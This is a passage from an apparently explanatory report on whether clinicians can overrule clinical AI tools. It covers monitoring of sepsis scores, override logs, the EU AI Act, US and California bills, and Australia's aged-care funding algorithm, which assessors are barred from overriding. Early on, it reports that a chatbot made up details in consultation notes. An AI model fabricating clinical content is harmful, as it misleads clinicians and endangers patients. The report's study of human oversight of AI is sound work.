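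The reviewers accepted the chatbot's message, with or without edits, in 93.3 per cent of scenarios. They accepted the same share from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80 per cent from the junior doctors. Independent doctors judged that the reviewers' edits to the chatbot's work improved diagnostic quality in only four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. An automated marker found that the chatbot's leading diagnosis was right in only 81.7 per cent of cases, so there were errors left to correct.

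The reviewers read the notes critically. They thought that about 40 per cent of the sections they read, across all three groups, needed clinically important edits, and they consistently corrected details that the chatbot had made up. Many of the other edits only shortened its long notes. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the reviewers and the independent raters sometimes wanted different things from a note. In interviews, reviewers also said that the set-up gave them too little opportunity to contact the patient directly, as a doctor normally would to settle a doubt.

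A reviewer also has to notice when the chatbot hasn't asked about a warning symptom. The chatbot covered 64.2 per cent of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than either human group, but this left the reviewer without answers about the rest.

Each review took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, but the consultation figure comes from an earlier study, and the doctors found reviewing hard work. The trial had no group of hurried reviewers, so it didn't measure how many more errors doctors catch when they have protected time. The case for protected time rests mostly on common sense, since a doctor with 20 draft notes to edit at the end of a clinic can't spend long on each.

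Another option that Habli and colleagues discuss is to let the tool decide the cases it can settle with high certainty and leave the harder ones to clinicians, who work on them without it. Clinicians could then spend more time on the harder cases, although they would save less time than the number of cases the tool handles suggests, because those are the easy ones. Nobody would recheck the tool's decisions, so the hospital would need some other way to find its mistakes.

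### Local monitoring

A hospital can look for an AI tool's mistakes by monitoring how it performs on the hospital's own patients. The hospital stores each output with the tool's version number, finds out later what happened to the patient, and calculates the tool's sensitivity and false alarm rate every month or quarter. Staff investigate when either figure crosses a limit the hospital set in advance. Whether the tool is then suspended depends on who receives the report and what powers that person has.

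The hospital should also do the calculation separately for different groups of patients. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 cases are in people with darker skin, and sensitivity for them falls from 90 to 50 per cent. The tool now misses 25 of those cases instead of five, but overall sensitivity falls only from 90 to 88 per cent, which most people would ignore.

With small groups, it is again hard to tell a fault from chance. If sensitivity in that group of 50 fell to 80 per cent, the hospital would expect ten misses a year instead of five, but an unchanged tool would also produce ten or more in about 2.5 per cent of years. A hospital that watched 20 groups of that size and treated ten misses as a signal would therefore get a false signal roughly every two years. It could reduce false signals by waiting for more cases or by pooling its figures with other hospitals', but waiting would leave patients exposed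 to any real fault for longer.

Finding the cases a tool missed takes the most work, because someone has to check a sample of the patients it did not flag. In the earlier illustration of the first Epic sepsis score, 820 of every 1,000 inpatients triggered no alert, and 47 of those had sepsis. A reviewer who picked their records at random would read about 17 for each missed case. The search takes longer when the tool misses fewer patients. If the score had caught 90 per cent of the patients with sepsis while raising the same number of alerts, the reviewer would have had to read about 117 records for each missed case.

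The Epic case is also the best argument for this work, because staff could see that many alerts were false but not that the score was missing two in three patients with sepsis. An external validation showed this in 2021. In this kind of test, researchers independent of the developer compare a tool's outputs with what happened to patients at their own hospital. Any other hospital that had the score could in principle have made the same comparison.

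Epic's later replacement performed better, but its performance varied between institutions, so a good result at one hospital is only moderately reassuring for the next. That makes it hard to leave the checking to the developer, or to a single academic centre that publishes its findings after years of use.

Even accurate monitoring can miss why patients come to harm. Habli and colleagues note that hospitals already have non-AI systems that identify many deteriorating patients, but that staff don't always step up treatment in response. To notice this, a hospital needs to know how soon somebody went to the bedside, as well as whether the alert fired.

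### Overrides as a warning signal

Overrides are easy to collect, because the record system can log them as clinicians work. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals waste this information when they treat overrides as failures to comply. It cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts, depending on the study.

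The reasons clinicians override a tool matter more than the total number of overrides. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons, and most of the examples in the table come from their account of a tool that recommends a heart-failure drug.

| Reason for the override | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the tool doesn't | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't show it | Add the missing information to the tool's data |
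| The clinician disagrees on the same facts | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is high | Examine the recommendation itself |
| There is no time or staff | The doctor will discuss the drug next week | Disregard the override when judging the tool |
| A local protocol takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist to approve the drug | Build the protocol into the tool |
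| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers him instead | Support the clinician |

A hospital that counts all rejections alike can draw the wrong conclusion. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a sound recommendation because they have never prescribed the drug, a simple count makes the tool look faulty, and software that learned from the count would stop recommending a drug that patients need. Agreement can also mislead, because a hospital learns almost nothing about whether recommendations are right from a junior clinician who accepts 95 per cent of them.

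In practice nobody labels overrides this neatly, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring the reason from patterns in the data. They work for a company called Altitude and have not yet published any validation of the framework. A hospital could instead ask for a reason with each override, but a busy doctor is likely to click the first option listed.

Changes in the override rate are probably easier to interpret than its level. If doctors on a ward reject 60 per cent of a tool's alerts every month and the figure jumps to 75 per cent in the week after an update, somebody should check the update. Somebody should also investigate if the rate is much higher for one group of patients, or at one hospital than at others with the same tool. Proposed limits on sharing override data could make it harder to compare hospitals.

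However, the log contains only the errors that clinicians notice, and the planted-error experiments suggest that they miss many. It is especially poor at finding patients the tool failed to flag, because when the tool gives no alert, the clinician usually has nothing to override. A hospital could watch its override rate closely and still not learn that its sepsis score was missing two patients in three.

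### What feedback can show

Written feedback gives a hospital or developer more detail about each problem than an override does, and it can reveal omissions. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, tracked what happened to written feedback on Hyperscribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's health record. Clinicians could type comments during or after a visit, and they left 107 between September and December 2025.

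Some comments helped the developers find faults. One clinician reported that the tool had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient, his daughter. The software logs each step between the recording and the finished entry, so the developers could trace the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at telling voices apart. Complaints of this sort then fell to two. Other complaints were misunderstandings that better training would have prevented, such as one from a clinician who expected the tool to fill in a field that needed a manual command.

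Error reports made up 78.6 per cent of the feedback in September and 30.0 per cent in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3 to 45.0 per cent. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their system of fixing and retesting works. It may well have worked, but these are percentages of the comments clinicians sent, not of the notes the tool wrote, so they don't measure how often the tool made errors. If clinicians sent 22 error reports among 28 comments one month and 30 among 100 a few months later, the share of error reports would fall from 79 to 30 per cent even though their number had risen.

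The share could also fall for other reasons. Clinicians may have stopped reporting problems they had already raised, or may have read the notes less carefully as they came to trust the tool. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their early adopters may have been unusually keen to give feedback. The percentages also count every complaint equally. The paper's example of a problem that needed longer investigation is one patient's data getting into another's record with no clear cause. A hospital should worry more about one such report than about a dozen complaints about a short treatment plan.

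The developers also ran a check that didn't depend on who chose to comment. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, most of them from real consultations, and the team used these to mark seven versions of the software. The median score rose from 84 to about 95 per cent. Nearly all of that gain came in one step, when the developers moved to newer language models. The four versions before that had scored about the same. The fixes prompted by feedback may therefore have improved the software less than the falling share of complaints suggests, at least on the qualities the criteria measured.

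Clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the criteria, while computing for all seven versions cost about $25,000. Canvas Medical, which makes the tool and employed four of the paper's nine authors, can spread that effort over all its customers. A single hospital with a dozen tools from different developers could hardly put that much work into each one.

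## Do clinicians have the authority to overrule a tool?

Ruth's doctor treated her for sepsis despite a low score, and nobody at the hospital tried to stop the treatment. A nurse who wants to ignore a high score can be in a weaker position, because hospital policy may require her to draw blood whenever the alert fires. People use "authority" to mean at least four things, and whether a clinician has the authority to act on her doubts depends on which one is meant.

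Legal permission means no law or rule makes the tool's output binding. Clinicians usually have it, because most tools only advise, but Australia launched an aged care algorithm whose results assessors could not change. A working means of override is a practical way to act on a disagreement, such as a button that cancels the tool's order or a senior colleague who can cancel it in time. Freedom from pressure means the employer doesn't push staff to agree with the tool, for example by ranking them on how often they accept its alerts. Protection from retaliation means the employer can't punish staff afterwards for overriding the tool.

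Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A doctor may be able to reject any alert with a single click, but she will probably reject fewer if her manager brings up her rejection rate at every appraisal.

The table applies the four tests to the EU's AI Act, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), two 2026 California bills (AB 1979 and AB 2575), and the standards that UK regulators set for doctors and nurses.

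| Rules | Legal permission | Working means | Freedom from pressure | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (duties start in 2027 and 2028) | Yes, for the overseers a hospital appoints | Yes, the developer must build it in | Partly, through a duty to give overseers authority and support | Only for reporting a breach of the Act |
| Right to Override Act (a bill) | Yes | Yes, with training | Partly, through limits on sharing override data | Yes |
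| AB 1979 (in force January 2027) | Yes | "Reasonable steps" | "Reasonable steps" | No |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Yes, as state policy | No | Only indirectly | Yes, if the override was the sole reason |
| UK professional standards | Yes, and sometimes a duty | No | No | Only for reporting a danger, under separate law |

### The AI Act's human overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the deployer. Article 14 covers the design of "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest rules short of a ban. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias too, though awareness may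 not help much, since a warning didn't protect the clinicians in the chest X-ray research.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that staff can't override a system they don't understand, so hospitals should start training them well before the duty begins. In an EU study that the paper cites, only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. A breach of the high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

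However, the authority in Article 26 belongs to the people the hospital picks as overseers, who need not be the staff at the bedside. If a hospital picked two people in its IT department, Ruth's nurse would gain nothing directly. The article also lets the hospital decide how to organise its staff when carrying out the oversight measures. Neither article bans retaliation, though a lawyer could argue that if a hospital disciplines an overseer for an override, the overseer never really had the authority to make it. The Act does extend the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. That would help a nurse who complained that her hospital had appointed no overseer, but not one who had only ignored an alert.

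Hospitals don't have to comply with any of this yet. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June 2026, expected the high-risk duties to start that August, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, has postponed them, the National Law Review reported. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. They will start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices. (Medical devices count as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess them before sale.) An allocation algorithm could therefore come under the oversight rules eight months before a sepsis score does. A voice scribe that is neither a medical device nor on the list may never come under them.

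### The Right to Override Act

The American bill comes closest to covering all four kinds of authority. Senator Edward Markey introduced it with Senator Richard Blumenthal on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It has no legal force yet and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Employers that use clinical AI tools would need a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this to be appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The right to override would depend on the professional's judgment at the time, so a doctor who turned out to be wrong would still have had that right, though she could face a malpractice claim.

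The bill covers tools that follow written guidelines as well as tools trained on data. It also covers many people besides hospital staff, including home health aides and insurers' reviewers who approve or refuse treatment. A reviewer who thought a patient needed a scan could approve it against the software's recommendation.

Employers would have to train staff in when and how to override an output, the tool's possible biases, and how its developer built it. Training may not help a nurse spot an error, but she needs to know how to cancel the order once she spots one, and that is much easier to teach.

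Each employer would also need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers and a place for any union representing the staff. It would meet at least quarterly to review how the employer was applying its policy and to suggest improvements. The employer would have to consider the suggestions but could reject them all, so staff would not control which tools they work with.

The most unusual provision limits the sharing of override data, meaning any record of how far professionals follow a tool's outputs. Employers could not share data about a particular professional, or about a group small enough to identify its members. Exceptions cover legal proceedings and explaining a decision to the patient concerned. The provision seems intended to stop managers from ranking staff by how closely they follow a tool, but the bill doesn't define "sharing". If a hospital's analysts could still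 pass a doctor's figures to her own manager, the provision would do little to reduce the pressure on her to follow the tool. Preventing this would make it harder for the hospital to identify a doctor who rejects every correct alert.

Employers could still review how the tool itself performs. A large hospital's override rates should therefore remain available to anyone checking for faulty tools, although a clinic with three doctors might be unable to share its figures.

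The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, a worse rota, a bad appraisal and the loss of the right to admit patients. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for each violation and up to $769,870 for each repeat. A professional could also sue in federal court. In addition to compensation, the court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each act of retaliation against an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 for retaliation against a complaint. An employer could not use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court.

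The rules of proof may matter more than the sums. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the same rules that protect airline workers who report safety problems. The worker must show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the override.

One gap is that the ban protects only professionals who reject an output. A nurse whose employer punished her for following a bad recommendation in good faith would have no claim under that provision.

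### California's two bills

California's AB 1979 is narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices will have to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed professional's ability to use independent judgment when an AI system's output informs a patient's care. The law covers AI that helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excludes appointment booking, payments, and routine documentation that involves no professional judgment.

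KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) described the bill as giving a doctor or nurse the final say, which may slightly overstate it. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*, the employer must take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals "can" exercise their judgment. A hospital might argue that it had done so even if a nurse needs a doctor's signature to cancel an alert and the doctor takes an hour to arrive. Nobody will know what the requirement means in practice until a licensing board or a court applies it.

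Licensing boards are largely responsible for enforcement. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that a violation counts as unprofessional conduct. That seems a poor fit when the professional is the one complaining and the hospital's managers chose the tool.

Hospital groups initially objected that the bill defined AI too broadly, but the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association ended up neutral. The medical association had opposed the bill until its author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, narrowed the wording, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language account of Mercury News reporting. It was unclear whether the law would forbid anything hospitals currently do, and neither Bonta's spokesperson nor the nurses' union gave an example.

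AB 2575 would have dealt with retaliation, but Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed AB 1979. According to *AB 2575* (2026), a bill-tracker page from the news organisation CalMatters, the final version declared that workers who provide direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgment, and it banned employers from retaliating against them. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law. The bill would also have limited one defence that developers and hospitals could raise in a lawsuit.

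*AB 2575* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes an early version of the bill that barred employers from retaliating against a worker for overriding a tool or for complying with it. An amendment of 23 April weakened this protection by limiting it to retaliation "based solely" on the override or the reliance (California Legislature, 2026).

The word "solely" makes a big difference. Suppose a nurse overrides an alert, arrives late the next day and is dismissed later that week. Her claim fails if the hospital can show that her lateness played any part in the dismissal, because the override was then not the sole reason. Under the Right to Override Act, she would probably win unless the hospital could prove that it would have dismissed her for the lateness alone.

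The nurses' union sponsored both California bills. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses the last line of defence for patients and said that corporations wanted machines to overrule them. Carmen Comsti, the union's government relations director, argued in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575* that nurses have a professional duty to speak up for their patients, including by alerting a doctor to anything they think would do harm. If Comsti is right, a nurse whose employer can punish her for questioning the tool has to choose between her job and her professional obligations.

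Hospitals, doctors' groups and health plans jointly opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association wrote to state senators on the coalition's behalf, arguing in *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review or supervision. The letter said an employer could face liability for trying to correct a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline, and so would have no way to deal with a harmful override. It also objected to the cost of the bill's disclosure rules, especially for hospitals that serve poor patients. CalMatters' summary of the final version doesn't mention those rules.

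Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly that nurses and other providers would still have to follow the standard of care. She also planned an amendment to make clear that employers could discipline staff for reasons other than overriding a tool.

The hospitals' objection is partly right. Suppose a nurse dismisses five correct sepsis alerts in a month without going to see the patients. The hospital would want to discipline her for failing to examine them, but she might say it was punishing her for the overrides, and both descriptions would fit. By August, though, the bill protected her only if the override was the sole reason for the discipline. The hospital could point to the missed examinations, so the letter seems to exaggerate how far the bill would have restricted employers. The letter also says that professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility".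 If so, it is hard to see why a right to disagree with the software should be so alarming.

According to Holland & Knight, Newsom said he vetoed the bill because the "solely based on" standard was impractical and the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

The word "solely", which had narrowed the bill, thus became a reason to veto it. His concern about expertise is reasonable but can be addressed. Retaliation cases usually depend on why an employer acted, and labour officials are practised at judging that. However, a hospital would often reply that it acted because the override was bad care, and an official would then have to assess the clinical decision. Legislators could let the Labor Commissioner take advice from a licensing board and replace "solely" with the test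 in the federal bill.

*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine bills on the California unions' list. One of them, SB 947, offers clinicians some indirect help. From July 2027, an employer won't be able to discipline or dismiss anyone based on software output alone, because a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. For example, a hospital that used software to score nurses on how often they followed alerts could not dismiss a nurse solely for a low score. SB 947 won't help a nurse if her manager was the one who noticed that she overrode an alert and took offence.

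A separate California law, SB 503, should give clinicians better grounds for overriding a tool. From January 2027, it requires developers to give hospitals documentation on a tool's training data, performance and foreseeable risks, similar to the information in the expiring federal model cards.

### Professional duties in the United Kingdom

UK professional regulators base their rules on clinicians' duties to patients. The edition of the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* in force since 2024 allows a doctor to prescribe only when she knows enough about the patient's health and is satisfied that the treatment will meet the patient's needs. A doctor who prescribed a drug because a tool recommended it, while doubting that it was right, would break that rule, so she has a duty as well as a right to override the tool. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Code* requires nurses to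 act without delay and raise their concerns when they believe a patient's safety is at risk.

These standards apply to any treatment or equipment. They are clear enough when the clinician has good evidence that the tool is wrong, but they don't settle what she should do when she can't tell whether it is. The radiographer in the Bristol workshop's scenario, who can't see the tumour that the software flags, could ignore the flag in good conscience and still be wrong. The sensible course is to ask a radiologist to look at the scan, but one may not be available.

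Professional standards also bind clinicians, not their employers, so they don't require a hospital to provide a quick way to cancel an order, or stop it from ranking staff by how many alerts they accept. British whistleblowing law protects workers who disclose a danger to somebody's health or safety, so a nurse who reports a faulty sepsis score has some protection. But an override isn't a disclosure, so a nurse who ignored one alert without telling anybody would have to rely on ordinary employment law. A professional code can't give staff the power to take a tool out of service either, because that decision belongs to the employer.

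### Do employers press staff to comply?

Most of the evidence of pressure comes from unions and their allies in the campaign for the California bills. Ortega told Capitol Weekly that healthcare workers had said their employers pushed them to use AI more and expected them to follow its output. She called this a "double bind" because workers could be blamed for following a wrong output and punished for overriding it. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a leader of the California Nurses Association, alleged that employers were bringing AI into work that nurses and doctors should do, and predicted that they would deny it.

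The hospitals deny the allegations. David Simon, a spokesman for the California Hospital Association, said that clinicians should keep the final say and that AI should assist them. The association also wrote in its letter that hospitals don't use AI to make care decisions. In these exchanges, Ortega and the nurses' union didn't identify a clinician whom an employer had punished for an override, and the hospitals offered no figures to show that such punishment doesn't happen. The allegations are plausible, but they don't show how common the pressure is.

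The most specific dispute involves Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state and federal authorities about how Kaiser assesses people seeking mental health care. The union alleges that an algorithm recommends a level of care without supervision by a licensed clinician, according to World Journal. Kaiser spokesperson Elissa Harrington didn't respond to questions about the complaint or the technology behind the screening tool. She wrote that clinicians make care decisions at Kaiser, and that AI and predictive tools support their judgment without replacing it. KALW reported that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI around the start of September.

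Not every clinician describes pressure. An emergency doctor at Kaiser, who spoke to Capitol Weekly anonymously because of the company's media policies, often corrects the notes that Kaiser's AI scribe drafts. The doctor also often wants to delete much of what the tool suggests about diagnosis and treatment, and didn't mention anyone objecting. This doesn't refute the nurses' complaints, because a doctor editing her own notes has far more freedom than a nurse whose hospital has a protocol for responding to alerts.

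Clinicians can also be under pressure to accept a tool's outputs when nobody has ordered them to. Hospitals often buy a tool to save time, and it is usually quicker to accept an output than to question it. If managers plan staffing on the assumption that clinicians will accept most outputs after a quick glance, a nurse who questions one in five will fall behind with her other patients. She may start to accept more of them even if nobody has mentioned her override rate. A ban on retaliation wouldn't help her, because nobody has retaliated. The AI Act's duty to give overseers "support" might help, but only if the hospital had made her an overseer and courts took "support" to include time.

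### Tools that work without a clinician

Some tools work with no clinician present to overrule them. AB 1979 addresses this by barring hospitals and clinics from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. Kaiser's mental health screening may be an early test of the rule. If the union's account is accurate, whether the rule applies could depend on whether recommending a level of care requires a licence, and on whether the tool counts as AI. California's definition covers systems that "infer" from their input how to generate an output, so a questionnaire scored by fixed rules might fall outside it. The federal bill would avoid this problem because it also covers tools based on written clinical guidelines.

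The ban doesn't cover companies that sell health chatbots directly to the public. Holland & Knight explain that AB 1979 treats these companies as healthcare providers only for medical confidentiality. SB 903, the other union-backed healthcare bill that Newsom vetoed, would have restricted therapy by chatbot and required licensed professionals to approve diagnoses and treatment plans written by AI. Opponents argued that clinicians would have to keep approving routine AI activity, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Newsom found the bill too broad.

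American states disagree about whether therapy needs a human. Nevada forbids companies to offer mental health chatbots, while Illinois and three other states require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional. Utah allows the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, which leaves only the user to overrule bad advice.

In places with few doctors, a tool may be used because no clinician is available. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, discuss software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and can work without an internet connection or a trained reader on site. An early validation there gave it a score of 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that, given one patient with tuberculosis and one without, it would rate the sick patient as more likely to have the disease 84 per cent of the time. Further tests may correct a false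 alarm, but a patient whom the software wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect other people.

Zambia has used similar software for tuberculosis and for diabetic eye disease. A study at three health facilities found that AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but Brown and Yamoah point out that patients had no formal way to ask a person to check the result. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and digital health services offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and recommend what to do. For some users, the chatbot may be the only triage they get before deciding whether to see a doctor.

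Brown and Yamoah propose making human override a structural requirement for all such tools. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how many patients an override would help. If the rule required a radiologist to check every X-ray, a clinic without one might have to stop screening, and more people with tuberculosis would then go undiagnosed.

A weaker rule might work better. It could let nurses or community health workers send a patient for a laboratory test whatever the software reports, for instance when the patient has coughed for a month and is losing weight. They wouldn't need to know how to read an X-ray, but they would need a laboratory that accepted their referrals. A radiologist elsewhere could also reread a sample of the X-rays the software had cleared. This would be too late for some of those patients but could show that the software was missing cases.

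## Are patients better off when clinicians can overrule the tool?

Laws that protect clinicians' power to overrule a tool are based on the assumption that patients do better when clinicians have that power. In Australia, by contrast, an algorithm has set the level of older people's home-care funding since 1 November 2025, and the law forbids the assessors who interview them from changing it. The rule applied to everyone at once, so there is no comparison group, but the Australian experience does show what can happen when professionals can't correct a result they think is wrong.

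### How the algorithm sets funding

Support at Home, a national programme, subsidises services such as cleaning, gardening and preparing meals so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews each applicant with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs that includes 11 validated clinical tests. One algorithm uses the answers to assign the applicant to one of eight funding levels, and another sets their priority in the queue. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can therefore cost the applicant, or the government, between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

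The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported how officials explained the process at a Senate hearing in 2026. An assessment can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs, and assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. Assessors can type notes into free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them, so a fact about someone that doesn't fit any of the set questions can't raise their funding. The notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards, within the funding that the algorithm has set.

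The health department says the tool is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not artificial intelligence (HelloCare, 2025). If so, it doesn't use machine learning, and the same answers should always produce the same level. But people still had to decide how much each answer should count, and they could have decided badly.

According to Hindustan Times, the best way to make that decision is to assess many people, record what care they need, and then track how well they do with the care they get. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. The article adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. They might partly cancel out, but nobody can tell without data on what happened to people afterwards.

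In 2023 the department tried out the questionnaire on about 22,000 people. It hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to review the data, and later released the review under freedom of information law (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. The review did not cover whether the algorithm would be good enough to replace the human decision-maker.

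Taylor Fry also found that the trial produced little data from some of the tests. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants took the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely gave the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

### Why assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the algorithm in a small 2022 trial in which actors played the older people. A May 2025 guide still allowed them to accept or adjust the algorithm's results. But the government had already decided, in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget, to take that power away.

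The department planned to give assessors the details in a new manual on 31 October 2025, only a day before the rule took effect. Under the manual, assessors could use overrides only for short-term services, such as end-of-life care, and for residential care. They were not to use "the override function" to move anyone between levels of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The software evidently had a working override, and assessors lacked only the legal permission to use it for this purpose.

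Greg Pugh, a senior official, defended the change at the hearing. He said the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25 per cent of the old home-care packages were at level four, the most generous, but in some jurisdictions up to 60 per cent were. Pugh said some people got more money than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds.

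Consistency is a serious argument because two people with the same needs should get the same help, and an assessor who is generous to one applicant may be spending money that another is waiting for. Pugh's figures are less persuasive. Some places may have had frailer applicants, and people may have left money unspent because they couldn't find anyone to provide the care. Even if all the variation came from the assessors, that would show only that their decisions were inconsistent. An algorithm could be consistent and still underestimate the needs of everyone with early dementia.

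An assessment delegate signs off each assessment. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was if they couldn't override the tool. Julia Atkinson, an official, replied that the delegate is a check, confirming that the assessment accurately represents the person. On this account, a human is responsible for the answers that go into the algorithm, but nobody is responsible for judging whether the level it produces makes sense.

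### How many of the results were wrong?

Nobody knows how often the algorithm sets the wrong level. The department told the hearing that it had registered about 800 requests for internal review since November 2025. It had finished 181 of these reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

That figure is weak evidence for either side. People who ask for a review are presumably more likely than others to have a wrong result, so 13 per cent may overstate the error rate among all applicants. But it may also understate it. The Act requires decisions about funding levels to follow the methods in the rules. If that also binds reviewers, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but they can't raise a level that is too low when every answer is right. Some people with a wrong result also never ask for a review, because they can't see how the algorithm reached it.

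Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in larger packages, so someone should check those examples. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people with complaints, said older people, families and advocates had also made hundreds of complaints about the tool.

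Officials couldn't tell the hearing how often delegates had challenged a result. This is a hidden drawback of banning overrides. If assessors had been free to override the algorithm, the department would have had a record of which applicants they thought it had assessed wrongly.

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that one family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. The government later made an exception for people with motor neurone disease, which tends to progress quickly. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, took such exceptions as proof that the tool doesn't work, but a tool can work for most people and fail a few. An override is meant for those few, and the government can't write a separate exception for every disease.

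### Changes that stopped short of an override

The department's first change, from 29 June 2026, let delegates send an assessment back to have wrong answers corrected and see both the original and the revised result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it, even if somebody then noticed a mistake. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround that saved the department from admitting there was a problem.

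The change should help when an assessor has forgotten to enter something important. But if every answer is right and the level is still too low, the assessor can raise it only by changing an answer she believes to be true. Most assessors presumably won't do that, and any who do will spoil the data the department needs to find out where the algorithm goes wrong. An open override would leave the answers unchanged and record the disagreement separately.

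On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock had co-sponsored it, and only the governing Labor Party opposed it. Under the bill, qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to be more transparent, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could have a backdated reassessment. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives.

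Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026) called these claims unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Even the lower figure looks high. A$6 billion would give 300,000 people an extra A$20,000 each for a year, and A$20,000 is the largest gap between neighbouring funding levels. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If Rae meant the cost of a single year, he was assuming that assessors would raise most people's funding. He may have meant several years, or included the backdated reassessments.

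Rae offered a narrower option, in which delegates could escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the health department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected this to help only a "small number of people" whose needs the tool doesn't neatly capture. So an assessor who had spent three hours with an applicant would have to convince an official who had never met her.

### What the inquiries found

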